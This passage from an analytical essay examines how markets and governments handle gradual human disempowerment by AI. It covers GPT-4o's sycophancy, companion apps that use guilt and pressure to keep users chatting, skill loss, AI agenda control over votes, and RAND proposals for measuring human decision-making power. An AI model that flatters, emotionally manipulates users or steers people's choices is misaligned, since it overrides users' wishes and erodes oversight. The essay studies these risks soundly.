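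Users and experts recognised the problem within days, and OpenAI fixed it without any law or lawsuit, which gives optimists some support. But to fix it, the company had to override the signals it had collected from users. OpenAI lists user feedback among the things its staff monitored that weekend, but doesn't say how much complaints mattered or whether anybody stopped using ChatGPT. The flattery was also unusually crude, and a milder version might have survived, as we would expect from Wentworth's argument about faults that customers don't see.

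GPT-4o's later history complicates both readings. The restored version gave more balanced answers, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good* (2026) still describes the model as known for pleasing people. When OpenAI removed it in August 2025 to make way for GPT-5, paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers preferred the model's warmth, and that their feedback had shaped the personality of its successors.

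OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. That week, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were again "revolting", partly because the newer model seemed cold. This time the company didn't give in, and noted that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure suggests that most people can do without an especially agreeable model. But OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, so its share among people who could choose it must have been higher. And 0.1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 would still be 800,000. Their protests show that customer pressure can push a company towards a more agreeable product as well as away from one, though they don't show that these users wanted the extreme flattery of April, since they were defending a different version of the model.

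### Apps that keep users talking

Companion apps offer AI characters as friends or romantic partners. Many earn money from advertising and subscriptions, so they profit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye, using an AI system to play the user in 200 conversations on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used guilt, pressure or another emotional tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

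The researchers then tested these tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who received a neutral farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who were told that the companion had one more thing to say before they left sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The difference in messages was 1.31 times the typical spread within the groups, a measure called Cohen's *d*. Researchers conventionally consider 0.8 large.

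People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a second experiment with 1,160 adults, the hook made them more curious but had no measurable effect on how much they expected to enjoy continuing. In the first experiment, about three-quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were being polite to the chatbot.

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine receiving one of these replies and to rate how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 74 when the companion grabbed the user by the arm, and 70 when it begged the user not to go. The promise of one more thing scored 43, which was not reliably different from the neutral farewell, although people found it more manipulative. A company that watched how its customers reacted would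 therefore have a reason to drop the begging and keep the promise of one more thing, which held people longest.

The stakes in these experiments were small, since an extra minute or so of chat is hardly a loss of control. A promise to say one more thing also naturally invites a reply. Nobody followed the participants for months to see whether such tactics make people dependent. Participants stated their intention to quit in response to an imagined conversation, and people may behave differently with an app they have used for a year. Flourish is an alternative for users who dislike the tactics, if they know what to look for.

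### Losing skills to a helpful product

AI can also weaken people's abilities by giving correct and useful answers. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. One group solved a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while the other worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

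| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without earlier AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without earlier AI | Effect on solving (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but participants with GPT-5 could pass that test without knowing any arithmetic. The exclusions removed about a quarter of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the AI group may have kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment tested people before anyone had AI, so its smaller effect is more trustworthy. The difference in skipping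 in that experiment was too small to rule out chance.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. People chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap, although those two groups had done about equally well beforehand. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which practising maths with GPT-4 harmed pupils' later work without it. A version built as a tutor did less harm.

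These results came from a test given immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of use. Nobody yet knows whether the effect would vanish by the next day or grow over years. Some participants may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the sidebar, in which case the skipped problems would be weak evidence of their abilities.

If the effect does grow, it would increase demand for the product that causes it. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder and asking AI again becomes more attractive. Suppose an analyst can write a report in 60 minutes by herself or 10 with AI, which saves her 50 minutes. After two years without practice, she would need 90 minutes by herself, so the same AI would save her 80, and she would pay more for it although it hasn't improved. To her employer and the AI company, she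 would look like a satisfied customer. The market could correct this if customers like her left, but leaving gets harder as they lose the skill.

### Is it a loss if people choose it?

Many people would object that the analyst has lost nothing she wanted to keep. People rely on accountants for their tax returns and on doctors for diagnoses, and hardly anyone thinks they should learn tax law or medicine instead. Someone who is tired, busy or bad at writing may sensibly let an AI system draft a difficult message. On this view, calling this disempowerment is paternalistic because it puts a researcher's idea of a good life above the user's. OpenAI appealed to a similar principle when it announced GPT-4o's retirement, saying it was working on a version of ChatGPT for over-18s based on "treating adults like adults".

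Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They don't count deference in itself as disempowerment, or mind people losing a skill such as navigating by the stars if they have GPS. They also allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. But their main measure can't separate sensible delegation from harmful delegation, because it records that a user handed over a decision, not whether the result suited her. They also didn't compare Claude with alternatives such as friends, who also call people's partners toxic and help them write messages they regret. Nobody has measured how often friends do this.

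Users' later regret is the most direct evidence against the charge of paternalism, because the users are judging their own choices. Some wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." But people also regret many choices they made freely, and they can't regret mistakes they never discover. Regret also appeared in only a tiny share of conversations.

A second reply is that a choice counts for less when the product has shaped the preference behind it. Schools, books and friends also shape preferences, usually without anyone objecting, so a fairer test is whether a person who knew beforehand how the product would change her would still agree to use it. A tourist would probably still let an AI system translate menus, but a student who is paying to learn mathematics probably wouldn't agree to a tool that left her worse at it. She might prefer one that gave only hints, and companies can sell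 such tools, so the market can serve people who want to protect their own abilities. The participants who kept chatting after saying twice that they wanted to leave are a clearer case, because the app was working against a wish they had just expressed.

Users' well-being is another measure of whether delegation serves them. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. The second study's title says that people readily follow AI's personal advice. The trial results don't show that the advice harmed people, but they weaken the assumption that people follow it because it improves their lives.

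The charge of paternalism is weakest when other people bear the consequences. When Claude judged someone's character, it was usually someone outside the conversation, often the user's partner or relative, who couldn't correct the user's account or rate the answer. Sharma and colleagues also cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict. Similarly, a doctor may be content to lose the skill of reading scans without AI, but her patients need her to notice when the AI is wrong, and they have no say in her decision to rely on it.

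## Which losses does a market not count as failures?

If a doctor's reliance on AI harms her patients, that harm is an externality, and economists have remedies for externalities. But they would not see a market failure in some of AI's other effects, such as claims handlers losing their wages and their say over who gets paid.

AI's problems fall into three classes, depending on how a market handles them. A self-correcting problem costs the responsible firm more than the repair would, so the firm repairs it, as with the airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. A market failure costs the firm and everyone else combined more than the repair would, but the firm bears too little of that cost to act. The unreviewed errors that cost a company $500 and outsiders $1,500 are a market failure if review would save them more in total than it costs. An efficient loss leaves some people poorer or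 less influential, but nobody could restore what they lost without making someone else worse off. Economists use "efficient" only in this narrow sense, so such a loss may still be unjust or dangerous.

Correcting a market failure could, in principle, leave everybody better off, including those who pay for the correction. But reversing an efficient loss always makes somebody worse off, so people will fight over it even if they all understand the problem.

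### What the first welfare theorem proves

The claim that markets are efficient rests on a mathematical result, the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Economists generally credit its modern form to Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu, according to Stiglitz (1991), in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*. The theorem concerns an economy in which prices have settled where supply equals demand. The outcome is Pareto efficient if the economy meets these conditions:

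1. No buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices.
2. Markets are complete. People can trade everything they care about, including future goods and insurance against every risk.
3. Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.
4. No transaction directly affects outsiders.

To prove this, suppose some other outcome would make Anna better off and nobody worse off. Anna couldn't have afforded what she would get, or she would have bought it. What the others would get must cost at least as much as what they bought, or they could have found something better for the same money. So at current prices, the alternative costs more than everyone's combined income. But that income equals the value of everything the economy supplies, and firms have already chosen the production that is worth most at these prices. The economy therefore can't supply the alternative.

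The argument fails when one of its conditions isn't met. For example, if nobody can sell Anna a clean river, she could want one and still not have bought it.

### Money, wants and tastes

The theorem takes the distribution of money as given. A market responds to people's wants in proportion to what they can spend, so when someone loses her income, her demand for medicine falls as if she had stopped wanting it.

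Economists have proved a second theorem, that under somewhat stricter conditions a market can reach any efficient outcome, however equally it divides income, if the government first redistributes money through lump-sum taxes and payments. A lump-sum tax doesn't depend on anything the taxpayer can change, so it doesn't discourage her from working or saving. Stiglitz objects that governments lack the information to set such taxes fairly. They tax things like income instead, and people respond by changing how much they earn.

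Korinek and Stiglitz are more hopeful about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, they argue that under plausible conditions a government could compensate the losers without distorting anyone's choices, even if machines came to dominate human labour. Landowners, for example, may gain from cheap machine labour without doing anything to earn it, so a tax on that gain need not discourage anyone.

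The theorem also takes as given whose preferences count. People who haven't been born yet can't buy anything. A dollar an AI system spends affects prices as much as a dollar a person spends, even if the spending no longer serves a human owner.

The theorem also takes people's wants as given. Stiglitz calls it a dogma of his profession that economists don't ask how people's tastes form. This simplification works well enough for explaining the price of yoghurt, but less well for AI systems that advise people, entertain them and keep them company, because these systems can change what people want. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture already does this. The modern Western idea that individual freedom is central to a good life, for instance, would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. They still think people can judge how different cultures affect human welfare,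 but the welfare theorem doesn't help with that judgement. If AI gradually taught people to want less control over their lives, a market that gave them less control would still pass the theorem's test.

### Why lower wages don't count as a failure

*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) explains why economists have traditionally ignored losses that come from changing prices. In a technological externality, one person's action directly affects another's well-being or profit, as when pollution from a dye factory kills fish. A pecuniary externality affects other people only through prices, including wages.

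If competition from AI lowers a call-centre worker's pay from $30 to $28 an hour, and she works 1,000 hours a year, she loses $2,000 a year. Her employer gains that $2,000, or its customers do if it lowers its prices. Her loss and their gain cancel out, whereas the fish killed by the dye are lost to everyone.

The worker may also work fewer hours. This adds almost nothing to her loss if the wage cut is small, because she had chosen her hours so that the last one was barely worth working.

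Large falls in wages can also be efficient. Suppose an economy's output is

Y = √(K × L)

where K is capital, such as buildings and land, and L is labour. In a competitive market with this formula, half of output goes to the owners of capital and half pays for labour. With 100 units of each, output is 100 and workers earn 50. Now machines add 300 units of labour. Output doubles to 200 and labour's half rises to 100, but people supply only a quarter of the labour, so they earn 25. The owners of capital and machines earn 175. If the machines cost nothing to make, the owners could give workers the missing 25 and still have 100 more than before. But they would be worse off than if they kept it, so the outcome is efficient whether they pay or not.

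In a perfectly competitive labour market, nobody has bargaining power, because a worker can find the same pay elsewhere and her employer can replace her at the same wage. A union that raises wages by threatening to strike therefore departs from perfect competition. If AI makes that threat ineffective and the employer hires more people at lower pay, efficiency may even increase in the standard model. This result can change if a town has only one employer, because a union may then offset the employer's power over wages.

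But workers can also use a strike to demand safer machinery or to oppose a government. When they lose bargaining power, they also lose this influence, and the fall in their wages doesn't measure that loss.

### When changing prices do cause waste

Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that the standard reasoning depends on complete markets and full information, which no real economy has. They tested for waste with a thought experiment. A government introduces a small tax, then gives each household exactly enough money, or takes exactly enough, to leave it as well off as before. If the government has money left over, the original outcome was wasteful, because the government could share out the surplus. The surplus from a small tax works out as

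Π − B

Here Π is the rise in firms' profits, and B is the extra money households need to stay as well off. Both include only effects other than those of prices themselves, such as pollution or changes in the average quality of goods that buyers can't inspect. The ordinary gains and losses from price changes cancel out.

With complete markets, full information and no pollution or similar harm, Π and B are both zero and the tax yields no surplus. In a real economy, prices can change things like average quality, which helps or harms people who did not cause the change.

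For example, suppose 100 translators work for competing agencies. Half do work worth $40 an hour and half do work worth $20, but the agencies can't tell them apart, so they pay everyone $30. The better translators could earn $28 in other jobs and the weaker ones $15. AI then lowers the price of translations by 10%. The translators' work is now worth $36 and $18 an hour, so the agencies cut pay to $27. The better translators leave. The agencies now have only the weaker ones, so they cut pay again, this time to $18.

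The lower price of translations transferred money to customers. The departure of the better translators is a waste, because each now produces $28 an hour in another job instead of $36. In total, the economy loses $400 an hour, and nobody gains it.

Missing insurance causes a similar problem. A student training as a translator can't buy a policy that pays out if AI halves translators' wages in ten years. She might have paid a fair price for it, and an investor who expects to profit from AI might have sold it, so both lose because they can't trade. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, argued that price effects matter when people can't insure against every outcome. The lost sales in the Layoff Trap also spread from firm to firm through the market.

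Critics questioned how much this matters, since small gaps in information might cause only small inefficiencies. Stiglitz answered that small gaps can have large effects, and that nobody had shown that the gaps in real economies are small. Other critics argued that private firms can do anything a government can. Stiglitz replied that a government can tax every cigarette sold, whereas an insurer that charged its customers extra for cigarettes couldn't stop them from buying elsewhere.

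The proof relies on the government compensating each household separately, which is the kind of lump-sum payment that Stiglitz considers impractical. So a real tax would probably leave some people worse off.

The result means that part of the harm from falling wages counts as a market failure rather than an efficient loss. It reclassifies less of the loss of human influence. If the student could buy full insurance, the waste from the missing trade would disappear, but she would have an income and no say over the work, like a claims handler on wage insurance.

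### Richer households with a smaller share

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

In an invented economy, output grows from 100 to 1,000, and the part that households direct through their spending grows from 90 to 200. Companies run by AI systems direct the rest. There are 100 plots of land, which all users rent anew each year, and every buyer spends a tenth of its budget on rent. Other prices stay the same.

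| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 100 | 1,000 |
| Spending that households direct | 90 | 200 |
| Households' share of spending | 90% | 20% |
| Total spent on land | 10 | 100 |
| Rent per plot | 0.1 | 1 |
| Plots that households use | 90 | 20 |
| Households' spending on everything else | 81 | 180 |

Households can buy more than twice as much of everything except land. They spend more on land too, 20 instead of 9, but rents have risen tenfold, so they get less than a quarter as much land. When the supply of something can't grow, a buyer's share of it depends on how much others spend.

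This is relative disempowerment, and households could still protect themselves. If they need 30 plots for homes and food, they can outbid some of the companies by spending about 34 on land, or 17% of their budget.

Now suppose the companies' spending grows tenfold again, from 800 to 8,000, with 800 of it going to land, while households still spend 200 in total. Even if households spent their whole budget on land, they would get only a fifth of it, or 20 plots. This is absolute disempowerment, because households can't secure the land they need even though they have more than twice as much money as before AI.

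The example leaves out some protections. Better farming could reduce the land that people need. Households that own their land can refuse to rent it out at any price, as long as the state protects their property. AI companies may also want very little farmland. Kulveit and colleagues include energy and raw materials among the resources that AI could bid away from people. Energy may be a better example than land, since data centres already use a great deal of it.

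Kulveit and colleagues describe another way to reach absolute disempowerment. Firms may stop maintaining supply chains that serve people when other customers become more profitable. If a product is worth making only in large quantities, a small group of buyers can lose it altogether. People could have too little food even while other things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, stay cheap.

Kulveit and colleagues count relative disempowerment as a loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct most of the economy's resources towards what it values. An optimist might reply that only absolute disempowerment matters, since Switzerland accounts for less than 1% of the world's output and hardly anyone thinks of the Swiss as powerless. But Switzerland keeps its position partly because other countries want what it sells and keep their agreements with it. People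 who supplied nothing that AI companies needed would have to rely on law alone.

GDP would show this economy growing tenfold. The more detailed national accounts would show the shift, with household consumption falling from 90% of spending to 20%. But a low share doesn't prove that people have lost control. Household consumption makes up only about 40% of China's GDP, largely because China invests so much, and people still direct that investment.

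### Sorting the risks

The table sorts several risks of delegating work and decisions to AI. Some fall into more than one class because different people bear different parts of the loss.

| Risk | Who bears the loss | Does the loss have a price? | Do GDP or share prices show it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost bargaining power | Workers, and others who benefit when workers can refuse | Lower wages do; the power to refuse does not | GDP may not change; share prices may rise | Efficient loss; partly a market failure where workers can't insure |
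| Lost expertise | Firms, clients and future learners | Partly, when experts' pay rises | Only after shortages or mistakes reduce output | Market failure |
| Unchecked decisions | The firm and the people its decisions affect | The firm's own losses do; outsiders' losses do only if they can sue | Share prices show what the firm expects to pay | Self-correcting for the firm's own losses; market failure for the rest |
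| Dependence on shared AI systems | The systems' users and everyone who relies on them | Partly, through insurance | Hardly, until a system fails | Market failure |
| Shaped preferences | Users, judged by what they wanted before | No | Both may rise with sales | Efficient loss |
| Irreversibility | Anyone who later wants to change course | Partly, when firms pay for backups | No | Market failure if people value the way back |
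| Interests of future people | People not yet born | Partly, through assets that they may buy later | Only where owners expect to sell to them | Efficient loss if the test covers only living people |

The loss of expertise is partly a market failure because one person's learning can help others. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A farmer who works out why her crop failed may tell her neighbours, adding to the knowledge that the next farmer starts from. If she asks an AI system instead, she may save her crop but add nothing to what her neighbours know. She has no reason to count that loss when she decides whether to ask the AI.

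Shared AI systems turn small separate risks into one large risk. If 1,000 hospitals use different systems, and each system has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, about 10 hospitals have trouble that day and others can take their patients. If all of them use the same system, nothing happens on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day every hospital has trouble. The average number of failures is the same, but hospitals are less able to help each other when they all have trouble at once. A hospital that picks the most popular system adds to this problem without paying for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise warns that failures could become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models.

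Firms have some reason to keep the ability to do delegated work without AI. Suppose a hospital could keep enough radiologists in practice to read scans without AI for $1 million a year. Each year there is a 1% chance that it will need them, and not having them then would cost the hospital $60 million and its patients another $100 million. The hospital's own expected loss is $600,000 a year, so it saves money by letting the radiologists go. But keeping them would be worthwhile overall, because the expected loss is $1.6 million a year when patients' losses are included.

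Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish delegation from permanent disempowerment, which they say occurs only when people have no realistic way of regaining power. This could happen while people remain prosperous. A society that delegates a great deal may be safe if it can still replace its AI systems and change its mind. The ability to reverse course is therefore especially valuable, but most of the benefit goes to people other than those who would pay to preserve it.

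Markets can preserve things for future people when someone can own them now and sell them later. A forester may leave young trees standing because somebody will pay for the timber in 40 years. But nobody can buy human influence over institutions today and sell it to the next generation, so the market gives nobody this reason to preserve it.

Economists could also object to calling any loss of influence efficient. If people value living in a society that still depends on them, each person who delegates work to AI may harm everyone else. Suppose each of a million people would pay $100 a year for this, and one person weakens that dependence by a millionth when she delegates her work. She saves $20 and loses only a hundredth of a cent, so she delegates, even though the loss across all million people is $100. If everybody does the same, each gains $20 and loses $100. This is an ordinary market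 failure, like overfishing, and everyone would be better off with a rule against delegating.

The objection holds if people value their common influence that highly. If they would pay only $10 to keep it, delegation passes the economists' test. AI could therefore turn a market failure into an efficient loss just by changing what people want. A generation that grew up with AI might value influence at $10 while its parents valued it at $100, and the same institutions would then pass the test without having improved. Users' ratings might not reveal the change, since users may rate an AI system highly when it distorts their judgement.

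### Why share prices give little warning

Investors have money at stake, so a stock market might seem likely to notice a danger early. But a share's price depends on what its owner expects to receive. For a company that will pay out the same profit D every year, and investors who want a yearly return of r, the company's value is

P = D / r

Suppose a company has sales of 100, pays 60 in wages and 30 in other costs, and makes a profit of 10. If investors require a 5% return, it is worth 200. It then replaces all its workers with AI systems that cost 20. Profit rises to 50 and the company's value to 1,000. If competition forces it to cut its prices so that sales fall to 70, its profit is 20 and it is worth 400, still twice its value before the change. In both cases, the workers' lost wages contribute to the gain in value. The higher share price would make up for those lost wages only if the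 workers owned enough shares.

Share prices reflect some of AI's risks. They should fall if investors expect lawsuits, new taxes or lost customers, so a falling price can be an early sign of self-correcting problems and of market failures that a government is likely to make firms pay for. A harm that reaches neither the firm nor its customers does not lower the share price.

Distant losses barely affect prices. For investors who want a return of 7%, a dollar lost in 50 years matters about as much as 3.4 cents today. A 10% chance of losing $1 trillion by then would reduce the stock market's value by only about $3.4 billion. Investors also have little reason to plan for a future in which nobody respects their property, because their shares would pay them nothing. A high share price may therefore mean only that the company will do well if the legal system survives.

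### Measuring who decides

If GDP and share prices can't show whether people still control decisions, someone has to measure that control directly. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the policy research organisation RAND, propose a way to do this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

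The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a question if they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can reduce people's collective control. In disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain a share of the decision-making power. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

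One suggestion is to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The table shows these measures for invented committees that decide by majority.

| Committee | Size of minimal decisive coalitions | How many there are | People only | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
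| Two people and three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Five people who choose from an AI system's shortlist | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With two AI systems on the committee, people still hold most of the seats, but they must all agree to decide anything without an AI vote. With three AI systems, people can't decide anything by themselves.

The committee with a shortlist has the same figures as the five people who choose freely, but its members may have lost more control than any of the others. Suppose three directors must choose between plans A, B and C. From best to worst, the first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. If an AI system shows them only A and B, A wins by two votes to one. If it shows them B and C, B wins, and if it shows them A and C, C wins. The AI system can therefore pick the winner by choosing which two plans to show, and the record will still show that a majority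 of the directors voted for it. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want tests of new AI systems to measure whether the systems shape the options that people see, as well as how many people take part.

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. People could still be in control in that state. For example, a board that requires unanimity has a single minimal decisive coalition, the whole board. The danger depends on who is in the coalition, so membership is the most important of the three measures.

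In the 2026 RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs. Organisations could track how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the system's authority covers one task or many. He also gives three reasons why people might not regain control after losing it: the AI systems in charge would have to agree to hand it back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complicated.

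If officials' override rate for an AI system's recommendations falls from 10% to 1%, the system may have improved or the officials may have stopped reading the recommendations. Planting errors in the recommendations could help distinguish the two. Decisive coalitions are easy to count in a committee with written rules, but much harder to identify in a company where a manager nearly always accepts what her software suggests.

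Individuals can also gain from AI while groups lose. Boudreaux says his own agency, his ability to set and pursue goals, has grown in many ways because he can now build apps and simulations. A million people could each report the same gain while AI systems took over more of the decisions they used to make together.

RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the coalitions that decide high-stakes matters, such as military operations. They want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary, which means keeping the expertise and institutional knowledge to do it.

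## Will voters and governments correct what markets do not?

Governments often correct what markets leave alone. They tax cigarettes, limit what factories may pour into rivers and support people who can't work. They can even reverse losses that are efficient, meaning that nobody can undo them without making someone else worse off. A parliament that taxes AI companies and gives the money to former claims handlers makes shareholders poorer, but it doesn't need their consent. A claims handler who loses her wages keeps her vote, so she loses less influence over the government than over the market.

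Voters can limit gradual disempowerment if they object to it and their governments do what they want. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will keep doing so, because AI makes states less dependent on their citizens.

### Why states have needed their citizens

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that states became more responsive largely because they depended on their people for labour, taxes and military service. A ruler who needs a new tax to pay for a war has to bargain with the people who can pay it. Kulveit and colleagues apply this to autocracies too. The governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers and reliable laws, and about two generations later both countries were democracies. States also depend on everyday cooperation. Most people pay their taxes and obey the law voluntarily, and no government has the resources to force everyone.

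If AI does most of the work, taxes on wages will raise less. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

R = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, including AI, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the tax can raise at most 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, 18% when it receives 80%, and 5% when it receives 95%. In the last case, the government would have to rely on other taxes. If it taxed AI companies' profits, it would gain more by helping those companies grow than by educating people.

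AI could also replace soldiers and police officers. Today a government has to avoid antagonising the part of the population from which it recruits them, because soldiers and police could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. A government with autonomous weapons would not have to rely on people who may have relatives among the protesters. AI surveillance might also let it stop a protest before it starts.

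Governments have their own reasons to delegate work to AI. A country that relies on human officers and planners may fall behind a rival that gives AI more authority. AI systems may cost less than civil servants in the long run, and they don't take bribes or build a following. Much of this could look like good government, with less crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues would still call it relative disempowerment if ministers relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what they meant.

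Members of parliament would still need votes to keep their seats, whoever funded the budget. In a country with independent courts and a free press, ignoring voters or weakening elections will also remain risky for some time.

Redistribution can make citizens more dependent on the state. If a government replaces lost wages with a basic income, people who live on it have no other payer to turn to, whereas a worker who quarrels with an employer can look for another. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that repairs the economy this way gains economic leverage over its citizens while they are losing their leverage over it.

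### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this future with countries that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists call them rentier states, because their governments get most of their income from rents on a resource rather than from taxing what citizens produce. Such countries tend to grow more slowly and suffer more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine explain it by the government's incentives. Schools, roads and courts make citizens more productive, and productive citizens pay more tax. A government funded by oil needs only enough roads and workers to move the oil to a port.

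Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so an oil state has a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI will keep improving. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials. Some people reply that certain jobs are safe because, for example, parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that parents' wishes won't help if nobody with money has a reason to fund schools.

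Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their revenue to find out whether the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. But although Norway and Congo depend on resources to almost the same degree, Norway has one of the highest living standards in the world, while nearly three-quarters of Congo's population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, according to a World Bank estimate that Drago and Laine cite. So where a government gets its revenue is a poor guide to whether it looks after its citizens.

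Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable, fairly honest civil service before it found oil. It saved the oil money in a fund that Drago and Laine value at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden finds it hard to judge how far other countries could copy this. The United States and the larger European countries are better placed than most countries that strike oil, because they already have elections and working courts. Drago and Laine are less hopeful, and note that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the 19th year in a row.

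Autocracies with similar incomes can also treat people very differently. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could detect plots early and defeat an uprising with drones. A ruler who grants welfare out of fear can also withdraw it once the danger has passed.

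### Does oil make governments less democratic?

Political scientists disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies might have blamed resources for harm with other causes. For instance, a badly run country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop other industries. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed the same countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. In many tests, greater reliance went with more democracy.

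Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-analysed the same data and found a curse that began around 1980. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person did so at less than half the rate of the others. With the threshold at $500, they did so at about a fifth of the rate.

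Haber and Menaldo also classed 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries as helped or unaffected by their resources, partly because most had become more democratic. Andersen and Ross point out that countries without oil had made much more progress towards democracy, so oil may still have slowed that progress in the countries that had it.

Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, also found a resource curse and traced it to changes in government revenue rather than to resource income as such. They attribute much of the disagreement among researchers to poor revenue data. Their finding, together with the change in the 1970s, suggests that AI profits will alter a government's incentives only if the government receives a large part of them. If the profits stay with the companies or move to tax havens, the government would still depend on its citizens but would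 also be short of money.

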